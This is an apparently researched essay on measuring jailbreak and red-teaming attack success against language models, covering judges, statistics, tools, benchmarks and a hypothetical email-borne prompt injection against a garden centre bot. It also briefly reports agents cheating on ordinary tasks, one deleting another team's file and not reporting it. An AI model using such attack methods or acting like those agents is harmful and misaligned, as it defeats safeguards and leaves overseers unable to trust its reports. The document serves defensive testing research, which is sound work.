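Attack success measured with frozen messages is a lower bound on what a live attacker could achieve, because an attacker who has the saved messages and can also write new ones will do at least as well as the saved messages alone. A live attacker with a small budget might still do worse than the frozen set if it tries bad ideas. The bound can fail if the judge misses refusals, because the measured success can then exceed the true rate.

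That is probably what happened here. The main judge was a phrase check, which counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of a list of set phrases. A second judge, Gemini itself, scored the PAIR prompts. The table gives the share of replies that each judge counted as refusals:

| Kind of risk | Phrase check | Gemini as judge, PAIR prompts only | PAIR results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0% | 56% | 80 |
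| Disclosure of sensitive information | 0% | 90% | 10 |
| Excessive control of tools | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Leak of hidden instructions | 0% | 70% | 20 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The counts in the last column follow from the published confidence intervals and add up to the 125 evaluations that Maiorano reports. They are consistent with 25 probes with five results each. If so, the last 100% figure comes from a single probe.

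The phrase check counted every attack as a success. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's safety training makes it refuse attacks that look like jailbreaks, though too subtly for the phrase check to detect, and that the training has no measurable effect on ordinary-sounding harmful requests. The first claim is plausible, but the second is not well supported, because the two columns differ in both the probes and the judge. The Gemini judge might also have labelled many responses to the plain-language probes as refusals. The reported p-values have the same problem, since they compare the phrase check's score for the original probes with Gemini's score for the PAIR versions.

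Gemini was the attacker, the target and the judge. It may write attacks that it recognizes easily, and it may grade its own replies too leniently. Maiorano acknowledges both risks and recommends using an attacker and a judge from other companies.

Re-scoring could settle much of this without sending the target any new messages. The software already ran a judge model alongside the phrase check, but the judge's output did not affect the verdicts. Maiorano leaves the full comparison of the two for later work, though somebody else could do it if the saved files contain complete replies.

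### Conversations that no longer fit

A single saved prompt doesn't depend on earlier replies, but the attacker's later messages in a saved conversation were written in response to the old target. Suppose the March bot admitted that the code was a flower, and the attacker then asked which colour. If the June bot refuses to describe the code at all, that question makes no sense. The tester learns little about the new bot when an attack fails this way. There are at least three ways to deal with this.

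The simplest is to save only open-loop scripts, such as SEMA's, which never relied on the old target's replies.

Another option is to replay the old conversation up to a branch point. The tester copies the first few turns, including the old target's replies, into the new target's history, so every target continues from the same conversation. For AI agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend also freezing the memory, the list of tools and the recorded tool results. The tester needs control over the history, which the garden centre's website doesn't allow.

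Replay can badly overstate the risk, because the new target might never have written those earlier replies. For attacks that go through the branch point,

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{reaching it})\times P(\text{success after reaching it})$$

If the June bot reveals the code in 60% of replays but only 10% of live conversations reach the replayed turn, the attack succeeds in 6% of live conversations. Replay is therefore a poor way to estimate how often attackers will succeed, though it works well for checking whether a fix holds at the turn where the bot once failed.

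The third option is to generate a new attack for each target under a fixed protocol. The attacker model, its instructions, the limit on attempts, the stopping rule and the judge stay the same, while the messages differ between targets.

| Method | What stays the same | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop script | All the attacker's messages | Regular checks for new failures | Can't respond to the target |
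| Replay to a branch point | The whole history up to one turn | Checking a particular fix | Uses replies the new target might never give |
| Fresh generation | The attacker, budget and judge | Estimating the risk from a live attacker | Results vary from run to run |

### When two success rates measure the same thing

Fresh generation gives two targets different attacks, so their scores may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as a survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. On their account, two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and if each does so accurately (measurement validity). They find that red-teaming papers often make invalid comparisons, similar to comparing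 two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

To avoid this, a tester has to say what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, and under what conditions the attacker works. The rule for combining attempts matters too. For a goal $P$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with $K$ replies $R_1,\dots,R_K$ and a success rule $s$, the quantity is

$$\alpha_K=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k\le K}s(R_k;P)=1\Big]$$

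Changing $K$ changes the quantity being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings, scored 89%, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which appends a computed string of characters to the request, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation was scored on the best of 392 replies per request, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient on a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

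Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much the sampling settings mattered. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings, with 49 replies for each. The success rate of a single reply stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because higher temperatures left fewer requests with almost no chance of success. The attack appeared powerful mostly because it combined varied replies with many tries.

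They also reran the baseline from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks. That comparison had allowed about 50 tries per jailbreak but sent each plain request only once, which gave a baseline success rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B. With 50 replies per plain request at temperature 2.0, the rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, and many of the others were below 60%.

The judges differed, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Temperature 2.0 is also unusually high, and an attacker who can't change the temperature couldn't use this method. Still, the result strongly supports giving plain requests as many tries as the attack.

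Two rates with the same $K$ can still be misleading if the test is a poor measure. The 160 requests in that comparison include a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which hardly anyone would call harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly breaks OpenAI's policy, while seven are borderline and two are fine.

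A judge's errors can also make targets with the same failure rate appear different. In one example, two systems each fail 50% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's replies. If it misses more of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags more of the second system's safe replies, the measured failure rates can be 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

They also suspect that a judge error is behind a well-known HarmBench result, Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the attack success rate falls when the target writes longer replies. Extra text at the end of a harmful reply shouldn't normally make it harmless, so the judge may do worse on long replies.

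None of this applies to a test that only aims to find failures, since it makes no comparison.

An adaptive test doesn't have to send two targets the same messages if it measures "the share of these behaviours that this attacker can elicit within 20 messages". This fairly compares how the targets hold up against that attacker, but it isn't a complete comparison of their safety, because a different attacker might do better against the other target. Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar point about plots of attack success against the number of attempts allowed, which reflect the attacker and the judge as well as the model.

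### A frozen set and a live run

No single test does all of this well, so it makes sense to run two. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend combining repeatable suites with adaptive search, because a fixed suite gives a steady estimate for the items it contains, while a search is better at finding new failures. For tests that change over time, they suggest keeping a stable core, adding new unpublished items, and dating each release.

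At the garden centre, the frozen set would contain single prompts, scripts, and a few conversation histories, each cut off just before the bot failed. The garden centre would run every item several times each Monday at the bot's normal settings. As a control, it could send the same messages to a small open-weight model on its own computer. That model's weights never change, so a sudden jump in its score would probably mean the judge or the test software had changed.

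The live run would take place before larger changes to the bot, with these parts fixed in advance:

- The attacker is an open-weight model stored locally, with a hash of its weights and a copy of its instructions. No provider can update or retire it.
- Every behaviour gets the same budget of turns, retries, restarts and messages. Plain requests get the same number of tries.
- The attacker practises on some behaviours, and the main score comes from others that it has never worked on.
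- The log contains every message, including those that the framework removed from the target's history, along with the judge's raw verdicts, the errors, the settings and the time.

If the software is deterministic and the seed is fixed, the attacker should write the same message whenever it gets the same replies. The live run still won't repeat, because the target's replies will differ. But a reviewer can feed the logged replies back to the attacker and check that it produces the logged messages.

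A fixed attacker also gets out of date. If the score falls over two years, the bot may be safer, or newer models may just have learned to resist the old attacker. When the garden centre replaces the attacker, it should run the old and new ones against the same bot at least once to tell how much of the next change in the score comes from the switch.

Full logs matter even if nobody plans to read them. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because existing logs lacked the detail needed to recompute the scores. Logs also need clear labels. Maiorano's published files include a failed first run, with errors for all 1,430 results, next to the successful one. The instructions include a warning not to use the failed run, and the scripts that make the tables are set to choose the successful run's folder over the failed one.

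Attacks that succeed in the live run can join the frozen set, but the tester should first run each one again. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes repeatability among the properties it uses to rank its findings. A search tries many messages and keeps those that worked, so some will have succeeded by chance. If a saved message works 10% of the time, it would fail ten times in a row with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, even after a fix that did nothing. The tester therefore needs to know the success rate before the fix to interpret the rate afterwards.

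New attacks should also have their own score, separate from the score for the original core. Otherwise the ASR will rise whenever the team adds attacks it already knows will work.

### How much could chance change the score?

EvoFlint broke Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 57 of 159 behaviours, or 35.8%. If those behaviours were a random sample from a larger group, the rate for the whole group could be somewhat higher or lower. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent results, the Wilson interval, which Maiorano also uses, runs between the two values of

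$$\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}z^2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n+z^2}$$

where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 57 out of 159, this gives about 29% to 44%.

The formula is also useful when no attack succeeds. The lower limit is then zero, and the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. With 0 successes from 45 probes, the upper limit is $3.84/48.84$, or about 8%. A model that resists all 45 probes could therefore still fail against about 8% of similar attacks.

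It is tempting to run the 45 probes five times each and put $n=225$ into the formula, which would lower the limit to 1.7%. But five runs of one probe tend to give similar results, so they contain less information than five different probes. For $B$ probes with $m$ runs each, and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same probe, the effective number of results is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Bm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

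If the runs always agree, $\rho=1$ and the 225 results count as only 45 independent results. If $\rho=0.5$, they count as 75, and the upper limit is about 5%. When no attack succeeds, we can't estimate $\rho$ from the data, so the cautious choice is to use 45.

Maiorano's intervals ignore the dependence between results from the same probe. For attacks that make the target use unlimited resources, the phrase check found no refusals, with an upper limit of 4% on the refusal rate. That limit fits about 90 results, which would be three original probes in six versions, with five runs of each. If only the three original probes counted as independent, the upper limit would be 56%. The paraphrases add some variety, so the best estimate of the limit is somewhere in between, but the data don't justify Maiorano's conclusion that the refusal rate is no higher than 5%.

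Which number to use depends on what the garden centre wants to know. More runs of one message help it estimate how often that message works on its bot, but it needs more messages to estimate how the bot would handle others of the same kind. When some attacks succeed, a simple method is to calculate each probe's success rate and base the interval on how much those rates vary between probes.

Adaptive searches have another source of randomness. EvoFlint reuses plans across behaviours, so one lucky early discovery could raise its score on dozens of them. The interval of 29% to 44% doesn't include this variation, because it was calculated as if the behaviours were independent. Measuring it requires repeating the whole search from the start several times, which few teams are likely to do because of the cost.

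Comparisons are more sensitive if both tests use the same behaviours. Suppose an update reduces the number of broken behaviours from 57 to 45 out of 159. If we treat the two tests as separate samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But suppose the update fixed 20 behaviours and broke 8 new ones. If it had no overall effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only about 4% of the time. This calculation requires a report that lists the result for each behaviour.

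### What to report

Many published results omit several of these details. Ulurmak and Kurban ask that reports of multi-turn tests state the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals such as a filter's score, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* adds the typical number of attempts before a success and the cost of each one. Promptfoo sells testing software, but it is sensible to ask for these details about any tool.

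A full report on an adaptive test would include:

- the behaviours, the success rule, and whether the ASR counts attempts or behaviours
- the target's exact name and date, its settings, hidden instructions and tools, and the dates of the test
- the attacker's version and instructions, what it could see, and which models and behaviours it practised on
- the limits on turns, retries, restarts and messages, the stopping rule, and the success rate at several budgets
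- who held the conversation history, and what carried over from one trial to the next
- the judge's version, what it read, and its error rates for each target and attack
- the success rate of plain requests, both with one try and with as many tries as the attack had
- the number of different probes, the runs of each, the repeats of the whole search, and the treatment of errors and timeouts
- the hashes of the frozen files, and how a reviewer can get access to them

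The attempt limits and the judge deserve particular care, given how far they moved the scores in MT-JailBench.

### Releasing the attack files

Publishing the frozen set lets anyone check the result, but it also gives attackers a list of messages to try. Maiorano released the probes and all the variants under terms that restrict their use to security research and education. According to the release statement, the strongest variants need further work against a live target, and publishing them as fixed files makes them informative rather than ready to use. This argument is not very convincing, because Maiorano sent the saved PAIR prompts to Gemini unchanged. A better defence is that the probes seem to be mostly variations on known tricks, and that the experiments used only test systems with fake secrets.

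Keeping the files private also has drawbacks. Ulurmak and Kurban note that private test items leak less but are harder for outsiders to audit, while published items get more scrutiny but become useless sooner. A tester can publish the code, the file hashes, and the logs without the attack text, and give the files to reviewers who agree to protect them. Those reviewers can use the hashes to confirm that they received the files the tester used.

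The right choice depends mainly on what the attacks can do elsewhere. A message that gets MARIGOLD out of one garden centre's bot is nearly useless once the shop changes the code. But if a message gets weapon-making instructions out of a widely used model, it is dangerous for as long as it works, and the developer should hear about it before anyone else.

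## Are these still the main gaps in 2026?

Red-teaming tools no longer lack multi-turn attacks. By late 2026, several popular ones could hold an adversarial conversation, though it is less clear how often people run these attacks.

### What the tools can do, and what they do by default

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products as of 9 November. It recommends Promptfoo for testing an application on every release, NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak for checking a model for known weaknesses, and PyRIT for security teams that want to script multi-turn attacks. It also lists Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, for general evaluations of models and agents. The table leaves out Inspect and adds Petri.

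| Tool | Main use | Conversations | What the attack learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning a model for known weaknesses | GOAT, in which an attacker model writes each turn | Replies within one conversation |
| Promptfoo | Testing applications and agents | Several strategies, including Hydra | Replies, and tactics that worked earlier in the scan |
| PyRIT | Attacks designed by a security team | Fixed scripts, and live attacks such as Crescendo | Replies, if the attack is live |
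| Petri | Tests with a simulated user and simulated tools | An auditor model, with up to 30 turns by default | Replies, including those on abandoned branches |

The gap in multi-turn attacks closed fairly recently in garak. *Garak* (Cankurt, 2026) lists GOAT as an addition in version 0.15.0, and the October release was only 0.17.1.

Learning that lasts beyond one conversation seems rarer. Hydra's shared tactics come closest, but are still far from EvoFlint's archive of plans or SEMA's trained attacker. Agent Security Index's checklist for buyers includes multi-turn conversations but not attacks that learn from earlier results.

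An ordinary run may also use much less than the tool offers. By default, garak sets no random seed, sends up to about 256 prompts for each group of related attacks, and collects five replies to each prompt, for a total of up to about 1,280 replies per group. It can alter prompts with programs called "buffs", but according to the command reference for garak (2026), it uses none unless the user asks. It does log each run in detail, so a tester can go back to the replies later.

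By default, GOAT picks five behaviours at random from JailbreakBench, a public list, and runs a conversation of up to five turns with the target about each. Garak's documentation marks GOAT as "active: False", which probably means a scan skips it unless the user selects it by name.

Anyone who does switch it on gets a very small test of only five behaviours. If no attack succeeds on any of them, the 95% upper limit on the ASR is still about 43%, by the formula used earlier for 45 probes. Without a seed, the next run may also draw five different behaviours. The garden centre could avoid this by using the custom goals option and including "reveals the staff discount code" in every run.

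Beginners may never get that far. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, introduces the tool with a prompt injection scan. That is a sensible first lesson, but a team that stops there still has the fixed list that drew the original criticism.

### Practice at the frontier

Specialist testers have gone further. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. Two of its 17 benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards hold against requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and both use single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

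These are the scores for three models from mid-November. The first two columns give the chance of a break within one attempt, and the last gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

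A one-attempt score is useful for comparing models, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of breaking the model at least once. Retries would add much less if the successes all came from a few attacks.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested more directly whether conversations change the results. They ran 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from several developers. The two methods ranked the models differently and exposed different failures. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations, according to Cisco, which sells AI security products and employs both researchers.

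The change in ranking matters more than the higher scores. If conversations had raised every model's ASR by a similar amount, a buyer could have relied on the single-prompt ranking. But the study doesn't show that conversational context caused the change, since a multi-turn attack also involves several attempts.

General guidance is also moving towards wider tests. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, covers models, applications, AI agents, and interfaces that accept images or sound. Under the manual, findings should be reproducible and outcomes measurable. The method has eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair. Only one is called exploitation, and it comes after mapping the attack surface, which means listing the places where an attack could enter. A team that follows the manual would therefore consider where to attack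 before deciding how many turns to use.

### Attacks that arrive through a document

Suppose the garden centre lets its bot read suppliers' emails and send replies. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the list of customers' addresses. The attack comes from the email, not from a customer, so a suite that tests only the chat window would never find the problem, however many turns it allowed.

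Nasr and colleagues' search showed that mutation helps with this kind of attack, but the tester first has to put the mutated text in an email or web page that the agent will read.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It checks whether an attacker can steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security, which is a reason for some caution about this claim, but realistic tasks could plausibly expose failures that simpler ones miss.

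Gray Swan also relaunched its human red-teaming contest in October to test AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Other languages, and pictures

Testing in languages other than English remains a gap, even in tools that support multi-turn attacks. For example, the GOAT attack in garak lists English as its language. A garden centre with many Polish-speaking customers would learn little from that test about how its bot behaves in Polish.

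*FERRET* adds images. Its attacker model can split a request between text and a picture. It also learns which opening messages work and continues them as conversations. It succeeded against Meta's Llama Maverick 21.7% of the time with three turns and 13.7% with one. GOAT, with the same image techniques added, reached 18.1%.

These experiments do not include a text-only version of the attack, so they can't show how much the pictures contributed. They do give some idea of how much learning helps. When the attacker picked its examples only from earlier successes, instead of picking at random from successes and failures, the ASR rose from 21.7% to 33.0%. That gain is larger than the one from adding two turns, although the two are hard to compare fairly.

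### People still find things that programs miss

Automated attacks may be less varied than those a crowd of people would come up with. Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 successful breaks (2.8% of messages), apparently for a contest held in November. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything.

If every message had been equally likely to succeed, at 2.8%, someone who sent 100 would have had about a 94% chance of at least one success. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 each. Many probably gave up after a few, which would explain some of the failures. But the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, so skill, or at least having a good attack, probably mattered a lot.

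The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, similarly says their team had jailbroken every model it had tried, despite real progress in defences. The speaker attributes that progress more to effort and investment than to models becoming smarter.

Human testers are still needed after mutation is added, as the human contest in Nasr and colleagues' work also suggests. People can find an unfamiliar attack, a program can make variations on it, and the tester can save the ones that work. Gray Swan already takes attacks for its benchmarks from its contests.

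### Harms that nobody put on the list

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. It launched alongside a list of risks in five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Artificial Analysis has left three of those areas entirely for later, along with malicious tool calls and attempts to extract a model's safety policy.

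Artificial Analysis deliberately started with harms that almost everybody condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse, because the right answer is usually clear. Privacy depends much more on context, and bias depends more on judgement. The index is a reasonable baseline, but it wouldn't measure whether the garden centre's bot gives out customers' addresses.

Some failures don't need an attacker. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's cheating test runs models through 25 scenarios of this general kind, with five repeats of each variant. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time.

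Testing with a list of jailbreaks would not have produced that number, because the requests were ordinary. Mutation could still help find tasks that could lead an agent to cheat, but only after the team had decided to look for cheating.

### The instructions behind the attacks

Testers and attacker models also need instructions on what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some didn't explain what would count as harm.

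To measure the effect, the team took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them. Each version named one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version used only the phrase "physical harm", the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest emphasized directions for making a particular poison. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions and refined them with PAIR against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks.

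The broadest instructions often worked best. On GLM-5.2, attacks about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest version and about 5% with either of the others. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to stronger refusals when a prompt names a severe harm. A broad instruction also lets the attacker choose an easier goal, as Zymet and colleagues' learner did when it could pick its own requests, so the higher ASR doesn't show better coverage.

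Instructions with examples produced an ASR of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower ASR (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). But the original five sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show that adding a definition would lower the ASR.

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. Neither effect is huge, since those factors would raise an attack success rate of 17% to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively.

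The comparison also depends on which models it included. Three of the five targets were Mistral models. Attacks succeeded less often on a frontier model the team tested separately. A wider mix of targets would probably have made the choice of model look more important.

A firmer conclusion is that a test can't rule out a harm that testers weren't instructed to look for. Feffer and colleagues call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery" and want testers to publish, or at least describe, their instructions.

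### When the judge changes what conversations seem to add

Earlier sections showed how much judges can disagree about one attack. In *FERRET*, the choice of judge also changes how useful multi-turn conversations appear. Its main judge was Llama Guard, and trained people also labelled 1,000 of the three-turn conversations and 250 of the single-turn attacks on Llama Maverick.

| Judge | One turn | Three turns | Difference |
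|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 13.7% | 21.7% | 8.0 points |
| People | 6.0% | 27.4% | 21.4 points |

*FERRET* presents the human and automatic results as agreeing because the same method wins in both. But the gain from extra turns is more than twice as large in the human results as in the automatic ones.

The difference also affects whether retries alone could explain the gain. Under Llama Guard, three independent tries with a 13.7% chance each would succeed about 36% of the time. The conversations succeeded only 21.7% of the time, so extra chances could explain the whole gain. Under human judges, three tries at 6% would succeed at most 17% of the time on average, while the conversations reached 27.4%, which suggests the earlier turns helped. The human samples are fairly small and don't cover every attack, so this estimate is imprecise, but someone who relied only on Llama Guard could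 easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Software settings can also hide successful attacks. GOAT in garak can follow several versions of a conversation in parallel. By default, it stops as soon as one version succeeds and passes that turn to the final judge. With another setting, it waits for all the versions to end and passes on only the last turn, so the judge may never read an earlier reply that showed the attack had succeeded. The documentation includes a warning about this.

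### The case for adding more search first

There is a strong case for adding multi-turn attacks and mutation first because testers can apply them to almost everything else. A better attack method can improve the tests for all the harms already covered, in every language, whereas adding a new kind of harm extends the tests by only one category.

Suppose a suite covers 20 harms in three languages with two attack methods, which makes 120 combinations. A third method would add 60 combinations, and a twenty-first harm would add only six. (This counts combinations rather than distinct weaknesses, so it probably exaggerates the advantage.)

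Stronger attacks can also reveal differences that a weak test misses, because when almost every attack fails, all harms and languages look equally safe. Feffer and colleagues first sent the attacker model's prompts without refining them, and the attacks failed. They had to add PAIR before they could compare instructions.

Multi-turn attacks and mutation probably help most when testing a well-defended chat model for harmful content. Most developers already have long lists of weapons and crime requests, so another blunt request adds little, but rewording a request or adding a few turns may get the model to answer.

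### The case for fixing something else first

More search doesn't help with a harm that is missing from the list. A rough way to compare the options is to write the value of a test as

$$V=\sum_{h\in T}w_h\,d_h$$

Here $T$ is the list of harms in the test, $w_h$ is how much a failure of kind $h$ matters, and $d_h$ is the chance that the test finds such a failure if the target has one.

Suppose the garden centre tests for leaked discount codes and invented refunds, each with a weight of 1. Its fixed prompts have a 30% chance of finding each failure. Conversations and mutation raise that to 80%, which adds 0.5 for each harm, or 1.0 in total. The team could instead add plain prompts to test whether the bot leaks customers' addresses. If those also have a 30% chance of finding a failure, they add $0.3w$, where $w$ is the weight of an address leak.

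The new harm is the better choice if $w$ is greater than about 3.3, which is quite likely here because an address leak could hurt customers and lead to a fine. If an address leak mattered only twice as much as the code, better search would come first. The numbers are invented, but they show that the ranking depends on how serious the missing harms are and how weak the existing test is.

If better search multiplies the value of other improvements, then those improvements also raise the value of better search. Once address leaks are on the list, improving the search adds $0.5w$ more. Teams with enough money should therefore do both, though the order still matters to a team that can afford only one this year.

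Poor judging reduces the value of either choice. If the judge misses half of all real failures, the gains in the example are half as large. False alarms are a bigger problem for search, because a search gives the judge many more replies to misread. Before paying for a large search, a team should probably have people label some replies from the test it already runs.

### Why there is no agreed measure of coverage

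With a good measure of coverage, the team could settle the argument by adding multi-turn conversations to one copy of a suite and new harms to another, then comparing how much coverage each gained. At present, the result would depend on which measure the team picked.

There is some agreement on the names of the risks. Gray Swan's five "general" risk areas are almost the same as the five in the Artificial Analysis list, which Gray Swan supported. But Gray Swan adds four catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and neither list includes weights for comparing, say, weapons tests with privacy tests. Iyer and colleagues' grid showed how much such weights can change a coverage figure.

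Testers also report success rates in different units. Gray Swan's weapons benchmarks measure the chance of breaking a model within one attempt, while its human contest counts each message as an attempt. Someone who needs ten messages to break a model would have a 10% success rate in the contest, even if that conversation always works.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, instead scores models by how much money it takes to reliably get them to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks the team tried. This score is closer to what a defender wants to know about a determined attacker, but it measures resistance to attack more than coverage, since a model that is expensive to break in those areas could still give out private addresses when simply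 asked.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many failures a model has. Testers of ordinary software can at least measure how much of the code their tests have run. But a language model accepts any text, often with pictures and documents, and two different messages may exploit the same weakness. If a tester finds 60 failures through conversations and 40 by using a longer list of harms, they still don't know how many are distinct or what share of the model's failures either method has found.
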